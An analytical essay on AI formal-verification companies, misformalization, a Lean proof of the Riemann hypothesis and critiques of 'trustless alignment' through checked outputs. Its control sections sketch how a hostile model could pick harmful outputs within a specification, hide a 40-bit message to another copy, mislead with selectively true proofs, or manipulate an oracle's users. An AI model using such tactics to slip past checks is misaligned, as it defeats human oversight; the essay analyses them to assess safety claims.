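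In his 2026 slides, Shafto suggests testing a formal statement by deriving its consequences in Lean and comparing them with the known consequences of the original statement in the literature. For example, a formal definition of "prime" that included the number 1 would soon lead to results that contradict the textbooks. The test works less well for the small statements a big theorem depends on, because mathematicians often never wrote them down. For one theorem on his slides, the formal version needed 39 definitions and lemmas, while the whole original paper had 19.

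Jonathan Gorard of Lanyon AI (2026) considers "misformalization" a fundamental risk of having a language model write proofs in Lean. He was talking about proofs that don't match the code they are supposed to cover, but the risk applies at least as much to questions, which have no formal version until a model produces one. Lanyon's own checks don't remove the risk, because they can show that a specification is consistent but not that it matches what the user asked for in English.

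Translating back into English brings a different risk. Achim says that Aristotle's output is Lean code with many explanatory comments. Lean ignores comments, so a proof can be correct while the explanation beside it is wrong. Harmonic's 2025 phone app let people photograph a problem and showed them a solution together with the Lean code. Someone who can't read Lean will rely on the solution. Shafto lists translation back into English as a separate research problem, since a formal proof contains much more detail than people want and the translator has to decide what to leave out.

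### A proof that all is love

Some questions have no faithful translation into mathematics. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, asked Aristotle to prove that "All is Love". It refused, saying the statement was philosophical and outside what Lean could prove. Tenev then said that the first version would have formalized the sentence, built a theory around it and returned "a correct proof that it's probably true".

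In Lean, a model could define "love" as anything equal to itself and then prove in one line that everything is love. The kernel would rightly accept the proof. Aristotle now refuses such requests because Harmonic restricted the product. Tenev said this was to steer people towards what Aristotle does well.

He also said that people had asked about biology, medicine, economics and finance, and that the system could build a theory for a surprisingly wide range of these questions. They are more worrying than questions about love, because the answers look useful. For example, a proof that a drug dose is safe would have to assume something about how fast the body clears the drug. If that assumption is wrong, the dose can be wrong even though every step of the proof is valid. Achim's limit to "quantitative reasoning domains" doesn't obviously exclude medicine or finance, since both involve many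 quantities.

Elsewhere in the interview, Achim says he expects that by 2030 AI will have produced several consistent theories that unify quantum mechanics and general relativity, and that physicists will need experiments to find out which one is right. "AI is not omniscient", he said. Tenev can imagine Aristotle one day taking current events from the internet, adding them as axioms and checking facts. Lean could then verify what follows from the news reports, but not whether the reports were true.

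### The thought experiment comes true

The proof Harmonic's founders had imagined came three years later, from another company's model. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. The function's zeros, the inputs it turns into 0, determine how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. According to the hypothesis, every zero has real part 1/2, except the well-understood ones at the negative even integers.

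The next day, the two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do this quickly partly because Loeffler and Stoll had added the formal statement to Mathlib well before there was an AI proof to test, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The reviewers only had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement.

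Checking that the formal statement matches the Riemann Hypothesis would not reveal every error in the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two kernels written independently by other programmers also accepted the proof, so a bug in Lean's own kernel is unlikely to explain why Lean accepted it. Mint adds that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

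This is about as strong a success as anyone could ask for on the first of Achim's two worries, that there would be a mistake somewhere. His other worry, that nobody could understand the argument, remains. Torres writes in the newsletter issue *No. 035* (2026) that the checks establish that the code proves the statement, but don't explain the proof. The Fields Medal winner James Maynard was delighted by the result, but noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Achim hoped that formal output would be digestible, and so far this proof is not. It may become so, since Alpöge expects the argument to get much simpler.

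### Axiom's three borrowed theorems

Nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom extended his method to many more zeta functions. Adding a number such as √2 or i to the fractions gives a larger number system called a number field, in which some primes split. With i, for example, 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Each number field has its own Dedekind zeta function, which describes how that field's primes are spread. Under the extended Riemann hypothesis, the corresponding zeros lie on the same line.

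Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) claims to prove the hypothesis for two infinite families of number fields, totally real fields and CM fields. Totally real fields come from equations that have only real solutions, such as x² = 2. CM fields come from adding the square root of a suitable negative number to a totally real field. The fractions form a totally real field, so the original Riemann hypothesis is a special case. The claim does not cover other number fields.

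The proof bounds a quantity from above and below. The main parts of the two bounds agree, which leaves an estimate for a sum over primes. The result follows from this estimate by an older theorem of Landau's. The argument relies at two points on published work that Axiom did not prove again. The averaged Colmez formula gives the value of the main part, and the two Brumer–Stark theorems of Dasgupta, Kakde and colleagues keep the error small.

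In Lean, these three results are extra axioms. Lean has therefore checked that the extended hypothesis follows from them, across about 1.33 million lines of code, according to Inc. Russia. It has not checked the three results. They are published theorems, and two groups of mathematicians have proved the Colmez formula, so the more pressing question is whether Axiom copied them into Lean correctly. A small example shows what can go wrong:

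```lean
axiom cited (n : Nat) : n - 1 + 1 = n

theorem one_eq_zero : (1 : Nat) = 0 := cited 0   -- accepted

#print axioms one_eq_zero   -- lists `cited`
```

The axiom states that subtracting 1 from a number and then adding 1 gives the same number. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so in Lean `0 - 1` is 0. For `n = 0`, the axiom therefore states that 1 equals 0, and Lean will then accept a proof of anything. The last line makes Lean list the axioms behind a theorem, so nobody can hide such an assumption from a careful reader. Someone who knows the subject still has to read each axiom and compare it with the original.

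In Axiom's case, few people can do that. The Colmez formula is an exact equation with several constants, and the proof uses it where the upper and lower bounds have to agree. Lean's kernel would not detect an error such as a missing factor of 2 in the Lean version of the formula, and that error would affect a central step of the argument. Nothing suggests that this has happened.

By contrast, Axiom's use of Alpöge's work is not a weak point. The official certificate covers the classical Riemann hypothesis, whereas Axiom extended his argument to a wider family of functions. But Axiom borrowed a method rather than a conclusion, so if its Lean files add only the three axioms it lists, the validity of its result depends only on those files.

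Outside review had hardly begun when the announcement came out. As of 30 November, nobody outside Axiom had compiled the code, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *仅隔9天，AI再破全实域广义黎曼猜想！00后华人带队再辟菲奖难题新路* (2026). Compiling it is the easier step and mostly takes computer time. Specialists also have to compare the three axioms with the published papers, as Inc. Russia points out, and check that the final theorems are the intended ones.

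Axiom has been open about most of this. The paper's abstract names the borrowed results, and its page on the preprint site Hexagon is labeled "A mix of human-written and AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts".

### True answers and what a system is for

A checked proof keeps people from acting on an argument that sounds right but isn't, provided someone has read the statement being proved and the axioms it relies on. An engineer who needs a bound on the load a structure can bear, or a mathematician building on another's theorem, is much better off with such a proof than with a fluent but unchecked argument.

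Other harms can come from true answers. Achim mentions users who check cryptographic code by asking whether two different inputs can ever produce the same output. The same proof can help the designer fix the code or help a thief break it.

The Riemann proof alarmed Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, even though it was correct. In a comment that Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including building better AI. He was writing about Anthropic's result, not about Harmonic or Axiom, but a guarantee of true output would not address his concern.

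True output also does not reveal what a system is trying to do. An AI trying to get its users to install a flawed program could prove ten true and reassuring theorems about the program, all of which Lean would accept, and never attempt the eleventh, which would have exposed the flaw.

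## The claim that checked output makes a powerful system safe

In a 2025 post called "Verified Superintelligence", Morph Labs promised safety as well as true answers. The company described "trustless alignment", in which people can independently validate every output and so get AI systems "whose safety doesn't depend on faith in their training process or architecture". The word "trustless" comes from cryptocurrency, where strangers can do business because anyone can check the ledger. Taken literally, the claim means that people could safely use a model with any aims, even hostile ones, as long as they accepted only outputs that a checker had passed.

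If checking a powerful system's output made it safe, that would be very valuable, because nobody can yet look inside a large trained model and reliably tell what it is aiming at. Developers have to rely on how they trained it and how it behaves in tests.

*A new dawn*, the vision statement of the successor company Math, Inc., makes the bolder claim that formal mathematics will let machines write verified code for systems too complex for people to grasp, such as detailed simulations of cells. It says this code will provide "scaffolding for verified AI agents and ultimately superintelligence aligned by default". The company doesn't explain how verified scaffolding would lead to aligned superintelligence.

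Jesse Han, who led both companies, gave a philosophical reason in *The infrastructure for the singularity* (Han, 2025), where he traced all alignment problems to "the insufficiencies of our language". He wants a computational language whose statements can carry guarantees of correctness. His verified superintelligence would think for a very long time, use formal verification software to examine and improve its own reasoning, and express its outputs in a form that a program can check.

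Christian Szegedy, then chief scientist at Morph Labs, stressed deception as well as error. The show notes to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) contrast provably correct reasoning with the informal reasoning of current models, which is "prone to errors and subversion". Formal proof has a real advantage here, because persuasive wording can lead a reader to accept an invalid step but has no effect on a proof-checking kernel. Szegedy was at Math Inc by the time of The Information Bottleneck's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026). The podcast's hosts summarized his case as a machine-checkable layer underneath all AI reasoning, with proofs people could rely on without reading them.

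Harmonic's claim is more modest. Tenev said on The Cognitive Revolution in February 2026 that Harmonic was not so worried about safety yet "because the outputs of our system are constrained". He expected the first dangers to look like cybersecurity incidents, caused by models that run on their own and call other systems. Harmonic's model couldn't send a request to anyone's email account. But he said the company would have to take safety "much more seriously" once it connected the model to the outside world and the interface was no longer just Lean files.

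### The argument, with its assumptions showing

Put together, these statements suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Every output of the system carries a checked proof that it meets a specification.
2. An output that meets its specification does no harm.
3. The system affects the world only through those outputs.

It follows that the system does no harm, whatever its aims. None of the companies sets the argument out like this, and Tenev uses little more than the premise about outputs being the only route to the world. But "trustless alignment" needs all three. The reasoning itself is valid, and Lean will confirm the core of it:

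```lean
theorem released_harmless {Output : Type}
    (released meets harmful : Output → Prop)
    (checked  : ∀ o, released o → meets o)
    (harmless : ∀ o, meets o → ¬ harmful o) :
    ∀ o, released o → ¬ harmful o :=
  fun o h => harmless o (checked o h)      -- accepted
```

Here `checked` is the assumption that every released output meets its specification, and `harmless` is the assumption that no output meeting its specification is harmful. Lean accepts the theorem whether or not either assumption is true. The file doesn't include the premise that the system acts only through its outputs, i.e. that `released` covers everything the system does.

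### Outputs that a checker can read

Like the startups, *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI system return each answer with a proof that a machine can check, an approach it calls "proof-carrying output". The proposal is meant for users who can't follow a model's reasoning because it is opaque and may be beyond human comprehension.

Where a task has a formal statement, the difficulty of finding proofs is becoming a poor reason to doubt such plans. Verina is a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. In mid-2025, the best general-purpose model in its makers' tests found valid proofs for 3.6% of the tasks with one attempt at each. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that Aristotle had "topped out" the benchmark by the end of that year. In the same tests, the general-purpose model wrote sound and complete specifications for 51.0% of the tasks.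 Outside a benchmark, there is no reference specification to compare with, so an unsound or incomplete specification is much harder to notice than a missing proof.

Most of what people ask of AI has no formal statement. A hiring plan or a letter to a patient can be good or bad, but neither can be proved so by a theorem. Math, Inc. recognises this and says that solutions will have to pass both verification against a formal specification and "validation" against the informal constraints of the task. It wants systems that "continuously verify and validate themselves".

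A kernel can do the verification but not the validation, because the constraints are informal. A person or model has to judge whether a letter is kind or a plan is sensible. If a model judges, people can trust its verdict only as far as they trust its training, and Morph Labs wanted to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

Szegedy has discussed the limits of formalization. One segment of The Flip Side's *Chris Szegedy on Co-Founding xAI with Elon Musk* (2025) deals with concepts like "cat detection". Nobody can write down formally which arrangements of pixels show a cat, but engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to a picture x never change the label f(x) that an image classifier gives it. In symbols, f(x′) = f(x) for every picture x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most a small amount ε.

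This robustness matters because tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, as Szegedy was among the first researchers to show. But a program that labels every picture "cat" is also perfectly robust, because its answer never changes, and it is useless for telling pictures apart.

### A specification that rules out harm

The claim depends mostly on the premise that an output does no harm if it meets its specification. Developers can make more outputs checkable and disconnect a system from the internet. But if the specification allows a harmful output, that output will still receive a valid certificate, even when the checker and the isolation both work perfectly.

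A narrow specification rules out little. For example, a program proved never to write outside its own memory may still send money to the wrong account. A specification broad enough to require that nobody gets hurt would need a formal account of people, what hurts them, and how an output leads to an injury. Researchers in the guaranteed safe AI programme hope to build models of the world for this purpose, but the startups have not shown any such models.

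Han is right that ordinary language is ambiguous and that a system may do harm because it misreads a request, but this is only part of the problem. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to get its waiting list under 100 names. The request is clear, but the system can meet it either by helping to treat patients faster or by deleting names. Han could fairly reply that a more precise language would help the hospital say what it wants. But understanding the request wouldn't ensure that the system tried to fulfil it.

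A system's own aims matter even if it can release only checked outputs, because a specification usually allows more than one output. If a specification leaves 40 details of a program open, with two acceptable options for each, then 2^40 different programs (about 1.1 trillion) pass the check. A model with hostile aims could pick the one that best serves those aims. It could also use the 40 choices to hide a 40-bit message to another copy of itself.

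For pure mathematics, people can close most of this gap. Math, Inc. points out that nobody needs to know the details of a verified proof to trust the result. A mathematician who writes the theorem herself can therefore delete the proof after the kernel accepts it and keep only the verdict. She then gets roughly one bit of information from the model per question, "proved" or "not proved", plus whatever the model might signal by how long it takes. Software output can't be limited this way, because people want the program itself.

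Outputs that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. For example, one program might copy encrypted medical records to a public server, with a proof that no readable record leaves the hospital. Another might publish old encryption keys for auditors, with a proof that it never touches a record. If the old keys decrypt the records, running both programs lets anyone read them. The Lean theorem above covers one output at a time, so it would not apply to the pair unless someone wrote a specification for both together.

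This puts the burden on whoever writes the specification. An untrusted model can safely do the proving, but there is no similar check on a model that chooses what to prove. The essay *Limits and Methods* describes how a proof checker works the same way however capable the AI that produced the output, while the ability to judge whether the verified thing "was worth wanting" does not keep up as AI becomes more capable.

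People may also choose specifications that are bad for others. According to the summary of *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*, Szegedy distrusts humanity more than he distrusts AI. Checked output does little to address that worry, because it makes a system follow a specification reliably, and attackers can write specifications as easily as legitimate users can.

### What the system can reach

Tenev's answer about constrained outputs relies on the interface and hardly at all on proof. A model that could only save poems to a text file would be just as unable to log in to someone's email. This is a strength of his answer because the restriction is easy to understand and doesn't depend on anyone writing the right specification.

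A Lean file is less inert than a poem, however, because it can contain commands that run while Lean is processing it:

```lean
#eval IO.FS.writeFile "note.txt" "Lean ran this while reading the file."
```

Opening a file that contains this line in an ordinary Lean editor creates a document called `note.txt` on the user's computer. The kernel doesn't reject the line, because it isn't a proof. A hostile author could replace it with something more harmful. Users can protect themselves with existing tools by processing unknown files on an isolated machine and passing only the finished proofs to a separate checker. Nothing suggests that Aristotle has ever produced such a line, but "just Lean files" is a safe interface only if recipients handle the files carefully.

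Morph Labs never planned to restrict its system the way Harmonic did. Han said verified superintelligence would interact with external software "at extremely high throughput" as part of its reasoning. It would therefore act on other programs long before it had a final output for anyone to check. In the same talk, he asked how to "liberate thinking machines" and said they want a world that can move as quickly as they do.

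Han did describe one safeguard, Infinibranch, a Morph Labs product that can save and copy a whole virtual computer in a fraction of a second. An agent can try something in one copy and go back to the saved state if it turns out badly, so that, in his words, "all mistakes become reversible". That is true of mistakes inside the copy, but restoring the saved state won't bring back an email or payment request the agent has already sent to an outside service. The premise that the system acts only through checked outputs could still hold in copies with no outside connection, but in connected copies each outgoing action would need its own proof.

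Harmonic may have reached the point at which Tenev said it would have to worry more. Its products now include Aristotle Agent, and it has extended Aristotle to C software and chip designs. Proving things about a C program doesn't connect a model to anything. But if the system also rewrites the program, its output is no longer just Lean files, and the rewritten program may end up running in a car or a bank.

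The more important part of Tenev's condition is the connection to the outside world, which depends on whether the model can run commands, download other people's code or contact online services while it works, and with whose permissions. An agent that works directly in a customer's files would meet the condition even if it attached a proof to everything it wrote. It is still unclear whether the products meet it, because their names and purposes are not enough to tell.

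### Dougherty's objection

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter about guaranteed safe AI, wrote in mid-2025 that Morph Labs' post "describes effectively a boxing strategy, not alignment", since people would still have to police the boundary between the AI and the world. He was nonetheless impressed with Trinity, and he described the technology he had seen at Theorem, whose founders are friends of the newsletter, as fantastic. He appears to be the only safety researcher who has publicly assessed the alignment claims of any of these companies by name.

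Dougherty is right about the classification, because a method that works equally well whatever the model's aims can't show that those aims are good. If the checker were switched off, an aligned system would still do what its users intend, but nobody knows what a system that was only boxed would do.

The phrase "aligned by default" has the same problem, and "by default" makes it worse. If a system is safe because people wrote the right specification, checked every output and controlled every connection, its safety takes constant work, and there would be no reason to expect it by default.

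Dougherty also suspected that the post conflated "verification" in training with the checking of proofs. Morph Labs began by saying that the leading reasoning models had "hit a fundamental wall" in training because they can improve only on problems whose answers someone already knows. A proof checker offers a way past this limit, since it can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody has proved the theorem before. The results of AlphaProof and Aristotle support that argument, but it is about making models more capable, and the promise of trustless alignment doesn't follow from it.

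Han's demonstrations used "verified" even more loosely. In one, several agents tried to start a server on port 8000, and the "verification condition" was whether they succeeded. In another, an agent played chess with help from a restricted chess engine that evaluated positions, "which we think of as the verifier". These are sensible ways to choose between attempts, but neither involves a proof, and a chess engine's evaluation can be wrong. Someone who hears "verified" in both the demonstrations and the phrase "verified superintelligence" could easily think Han had shown an early version of the same guarantee.

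Dougherty distinguished boxing from alignment, then wondered whether the distinction mattered or was only "a narcissism of small differences". That depends on the use. If someone writes a lemma herself and has a model prove it on an isolated computer, the model's other aims matter very little. Math, Inc. has much wider plans, including agents that work on protein design, cures for disease and the development of AI algorithms. In these fields the specification will cover only part of what matters, and a model's aims will affect what it does with the rest. Customers will also be tempted to skip the check when a proof takes too long.

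### The question-answering machine

Safety researchers were debating a similar proposal long before the startups existed. *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines "oracle" AI, a confined system that can only answer questions. This seems to be a natural compromise, because people would benefit from a superior intelligence without giving it any means to act.

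They concluded that an oracle would be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous, mainly because of the people who use it. An oracle that wanted something done in the world could try to get a person to do it by misleading, befriending or frightening its questioners, or by offering them a design with a hidden purpose. Even if it had no bad intentions, people could become so dependent on its answers that they stopped making their own decisions.

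Requiring proofs makes an oracle considerably less able to manipulate its questioner. A Lean theorem contains no flattery or threats, and it can't be false. If the questioner writes the theorem and sees only whether it was proved, the oracle has almost no way to manipulate her except by choosing which theorems to prove. The benefit shrinks once the system adds unchecked explanations in English, as Aristotle does in its comments.

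A proof protects less well against a design with a hidden purpose. Suppose an oracle delivers a controller for a power station, with a proof that it keeps the voltage within limits. The engineers can be sure about the voltage, but they may not know why the controller is ten times as complicated as they expected, or what the extra parts do when the station is disconnected from the grid.

Users can also turn an oracle into an agent. In the same newsletter, Dougherty mentioned this criticism of Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's plan for a system that explains and predicts instead of pursuing goals. Users need only a short script that prompts the oracle for the next action, runs the answer as a command, reports the result and repeats. The oracle still only answers questions, but the combined system acts in the world as fast as the script can run.

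With a proof-based oracle, the script could refuse any command that came without a proof. That would be an improvement if someone could specify in advance, for every situation the script might encounter, which commands are harmless. So trying to keep the system from acting leads back to the earlier problem of writing a specification that rules out harm.

### Why build the box anyway

The companies' best reply to Dougherty is that a box that works is still worth having. Banks require a second signature on large payments, which protects them from both dishonest and careless clerks without their having to know any clerk's motives. Unlike a second signatory, a proof checker doesn't get tired and can't be bribed.

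In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes a stricter design. The most powerful neural networks would write ordinary programs with proofs, and people would check the proofs and deploy only the programs, not the networks. The checking takes about 300 lines of Python, however complicated the proofs are. His team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

This design comes much closer to meeting the premise that the system acts only through checked outputs, because the network isn't running when people use what it made. It can't react to events or exploit a situation it didn't foresee. The specification still has to be right, and some abilities may be hard to extract from the network. A program that recognises cats, for instance, is hard to write except as another neural network. Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract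 a growing share of their knowledge. If he is right, more capable AI could be easier to control.

The chance that a system is hostile and does harm is the chance that it is hostile multiplied by the chance that a hostile system gets through the box. If, to use invented figures, the first is 10% and the second is 5%, the result is 0.5%. The 5% is too optimistic if it comes from tests on well-behaved models, since a capable hostile system would search for weak specifications and careless users. If it got through half the time, the result would be 5%. The box is well worth building in either case.

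"Trustless" is also the wrong word, because safety depends on training as long as the box sometimes fails. Better training that halves the chance of a hostile system also halves the chance of harm. The box would never fail only if the specification excluded every harm and the system could affect nothing except through its checked output.

A box also protects people only from the system inside it. David Dalrymple, who until recently directed the British government-funded Safeguarded AI programme, was among the strongest advocates of formal verification in AI safety. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he still considers verified software and proof infrastructure essential. But he no longer thinks it plausible that the world will coordinate on using AI safely, so some developers will run powerful systems without a box. He now puts more weight on whether aligned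 AI systems can cooperate to defend against the others. Those defending systems would need good aims of their own, which checking their outputs can't supply. Dalrymple was not judging Morph Labs or Math Inc.

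## The case for verified software as protection

Proofs could still help against AI systems that other people run without containment, if the proofs ruled out exploitable flaws in the software everybody depends on, such as the software in web servers, phones and power grids. Most of the companies' commercial plans rest on this argument, which holds even if no AI system is aligned.

Theorem, which Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal launched in 2025, makes the clearest case. It argues that models are getting better at writing code, and code has bugs. Attacks using AI will be faster and more frequent, while human code review "will not scale". The company's launch statement calls AIs "untrusted generators" and asks for "robust, scalable methods for overseeing their solutions". With such methods, people could use AI in critical systems without fully understanding how it behaves in situations unlike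 those in its training.

Someone who reviews 300 lines of code an hour gets through 2,400 in an eight-hour day. If a team's models write 50,000 lines a day, the team needs about 21 full-time reviewers, and tired reviewers miss things. If each program comes with a proof that it meets its specification, people read only the specification, and software checks the proof. This saves work only when the specification is much shorter than the program, which is true of a rule like "never write outside this block of memory" but may not be true of a tax calculation.

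Harmonic, Axiom and Logical Intelligence all want to verify code the way they verify mathematics, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in March 2026. Vlad Tenev of Harmonic told Axios that he expects "the vast majority of software and hardware" to be "AI-generated and formally verified". Carina Hong of Axiom argued in an interview with Madrona, one of her investors, that today's AI products rest on language models and predictive statistics, and that a system built on probabilities should also have a deterministic part (*AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*). That argument relies partly on symmetry, which is a weak reason to adopt verification. Her better argument was that "programming gives you output; math gives you property". Running a program shows what it does with one input, whereas a proof can cover every input.

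People without a commercial interest also worry about buggy code. A Carnegie Mellon study from January 2026, cited in the New York Times report, found that AI coding tools speed up development but can also degrade the code and so slow projects down later.

### Two flaws in PHP

The worry about attackers is also well supported. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws, either of which could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Six days later, when Harmonic extended Aristotle to C programs and Verilog chip designs, Aditya Soni of Reuters wrote that researchers had "recently used the technology to uncover critical bugs in PHP". A reader could easily take "the technology" to mean Aristotle.

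The claim that AI found the PHP flaw almost certainly refers to AI in general, not to Harmonic's Aristotle. A researcher at the security firm Calif identified the exploitable flaw on 11 August using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Another firm, Wiz, worked independently using its own Wiz Atlas, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). Neither account mentions Aristotle. The discovery is evidence of the danger Harmonic wants to address, but not of how well its product works.

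The flaws also show what a proof might have caught. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) traces them to how PHP handles running out of memory. When a PHP process runs out, it jumps straight to its cleanup code. If it was halfway through building a data structure, the unfinished structure stays in memory, and the cleanup code treats it as complete. An attacker who sends the right request can control what the leftover bytes contain. The maintainers had known of the underlying problem since 2024 but hadn't seen how anyone could exploit it, whereas researchers using AI had a working attack within two weeks.

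Ordinary tests rarely run out of memory at the moment that triggers the bug. Someone trying to prove that the cleanup code only handles complete data would have to consider the jump at every point where it can happen, and the proof would fail at the first point where the data is incomplete. But the proof would expose the bug only if the formal model of PHP allows memory to run out. If the model had assumed enough memory for simplicity, the proof would have been valid for that model and the bug would still be in the code.

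Faster attacks make prevention more attractive than it used to be. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP that a demonstration of an attack used to take a month or two to appear and another month or two to reach criminals' toolkits, but that this now takes hours or days (Khaleej Times, *'Tech debt coming due'*, 2026). By his figures, attackers only ever exploit 5 or 6% of known flaws, and he sees no sign of that share rising.

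### A program that stays in its folder

Proof-carrying code is code delivered with a proof of a stated property that the recipient can check independently. George Necula and Peter Lee developed the idea in the 1990s for people who want to run a stranger's program. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, so the recipient, who may have much less computing power, only has to check it, which is easier.

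A research prototype called Proof-Carrying Code Completions applies this to language models. It targets path traversal, a common weakness in programs that open files by name. On most systems `..` means "the folder above". If a program is supposed to show only files from the folder `reports`, someone who asks for `../salaries.txt` may get a file from outside that folder. The prototype finds every call to a dangerous function, such as one that opens a file, and generates a condition that must hold before the call. Using the verification language Dafny, the model then has to write code together with a proof that the condition always holds. People using the prototype don't need to write any formal logic.

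Here is a much simplified version of the idea (not the prototype's own code):

```dafny
method OpenReport(name: string)
  requires name != ".."
{ /* trusted code opens "reports/" + name */ }

method Show(name: string) {
  OpenReport(name);                       // rejected
}

method ShowChecked(name: string) {
  if name != ".." { OpenReport(name); }   // accepted
}
```

The `requires` line states the condition. Dafny rejects `Show` because a user could type `..`, and accepts `ShowChecked` because the test before the call excludes that case. No human has to review either method, and it doesn't matter which model wrote them.

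Unfortunately the condition is too weak. The name `../salaries.txt` isn't equal to `..`, so it passes the test, and the program opens a file outside the folder with a valid proof attached. A better condition also forbids slashes:

```dafny
  requires name != ".." && '/' !in name
```

Dafny now also rejects `ShowChecked` until somebody strengthens its test. Even this condition doesn't cover symbolic links, which are folder entries that lead to a file elsewhere. If `reports` contains a link called `summary` that leads to the salary file, the name `summary` satisfies the condition.

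The real prototype is more rigorous than this. Its makers report that its Dafny code provably avoided the weakness they studied, with one attempt per program and about 3,350 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Python code from GPT-4 came with no such assurance. But even with a proof about folders, the program may show the wrong report, send a permitted file to the wrong person, or have some other weakness that its makers never put on the list of dangerous functions.

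Still, this is a favourable case for verification, because the same rule applies to thousands of programs. Experts can write the condition once, debate details such as slashes and links, correct it, and then use it everywhere. That is far easier than writing a new specification for each program, and it removes much of the specification gap for faults that look alike across programs, including memory errors like PHP's.

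Engineers already prove such properties for software in wide use. In August 2026 the company Runtime Verification announced a Lean proof about Binder, the part of Android that passes messages between programs on three billion devices. The proof covers the component that decodes incoming bytes, some of which may come from an attacker, and shows that it never panics (stops with a fatal error) on any input from an ordinary program. Two tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate the production code from Rust into Lean, so the result also depends on their translation being correct. The absence of panics doesn't show that the component decodes messages correctly. Runtime Verification isn't one of the new AI companies, but those companies want to make this kind of work cheap.

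### VERINA, CLEVER and the later scores

The companies most often base their claims on VERINA, the benchmark of 189 Lean tasks mentioned earlier. Researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta curated the tasks by hand. Each task has an English description, a reference program, a formal specification and tests. The benchmark separately measures whether a model can write the program, write the specification, and prove that a program meets its specification.

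The 2025 results given earlier, 51.0% for specifications and 3.6% for proofs, are for OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model VERINA tested. The model also wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks. A specification counted as correct only if it allowed every right answer and ruled out every wrong one.

CLEVER, a set of 161 problems from the same period, is stricter about specifications. A model first has to write a specification that matches one hidden from it, and then write a Lean program that provably satisfies the specification. CLEVER excludes specifications that reveal how to write the program or that a trivial program could satisfy, which would rule out the first sorting specification above. None of the methods tested did well at the whole task.

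Harmonic later ran Aristotle on VERINA, and its *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the system resolved 96.8% of the benchmark. For each task, Aristotle received a program and a specification and had to determine whether the program met the specification. It proved that the program did in 160 cases and that it didn't in 23, leaving six undecided.

Harmonic also counts disproofs, so its test differs slightly from the one o4-mini took. If 23 of the 189 statements are false, no prover could have proved more than 166 of them, or 87.8%. Aristotle's 160 proofs are 84.7% of the whole set and 96.4% of the provable statements. The improvement over o4-mini's 3.6% is very large by any of these measures.

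The 23 disproofs may be the most useful part of the result. Although people had curated these tasks carefully, the program and the specification disagreed in about one in eight. One task is to find the *k* most frequent numbers in a list. For the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 and *k* = 2, the answer has to contain 4 and 1, which appear twice each. The specification requires the number that comes first in the list to also come first in the answer, but the program doesn't always follow that rule. Aristotle found this list and used it to refute the claim that the program and the specification agree.

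Harmonic blames the specification, but Lean has shown only that either the specification or the program must change. If the customer wants ties in order of appearance, the program is wrong. A prover is therefore useful for checking specifications when there is an independent program to compare them with. The comparison would not reveal the error if a model had misunderstood the customer and written both the specification and the program from that misunderstanding.

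The published refutation also uses a Lean command called `native_decide`, which compiles and runs a calculation instead of passing every step through the kernel, so the result depends on Lean's compiler too. Anyone can redo the calculation by hand for a list of five numbers, but the buyer of a long proof should ask whether it uses `native_decide`.

Axiom's claimed score is higher but much harder to interpret. According to Madrona, AxiomProver reached 98.93% on "a Lean software verification benchmark" where "leading alternatives" solve 11 to 12%. Hong named two of these alternatives, DeepSeek Prover and Goedel-Prover, which are older systems that specialise in proofs. The interview's automatic transcript calls the benchmark "code variant", probably a mishearing of VERINA. If so, Axiom must have counted something other than one mark for each of VERINA's 189 tasks, since 187 correct would give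 98.94% and 186 would give 98.41%. The interview also doesn't make clear whether the system received the specifications or wrote them, or whether disproofs counted.

| System | What it had to do | Result | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Write VERINA programs | 61.4% | VERINA's makers |
| o4-mini | Write VERINA specifications | 51.0% | VERINA's makers |
| o4-mini | Prove VERINA programs correct | 3.6% | VERINA's makers |
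| Aristotle | Prove or refute given VERINA pairs | 96.8% | Harmonic |
| AxiomProver | Unclear, on a Lean benchmark | 98.93% | Axiom |

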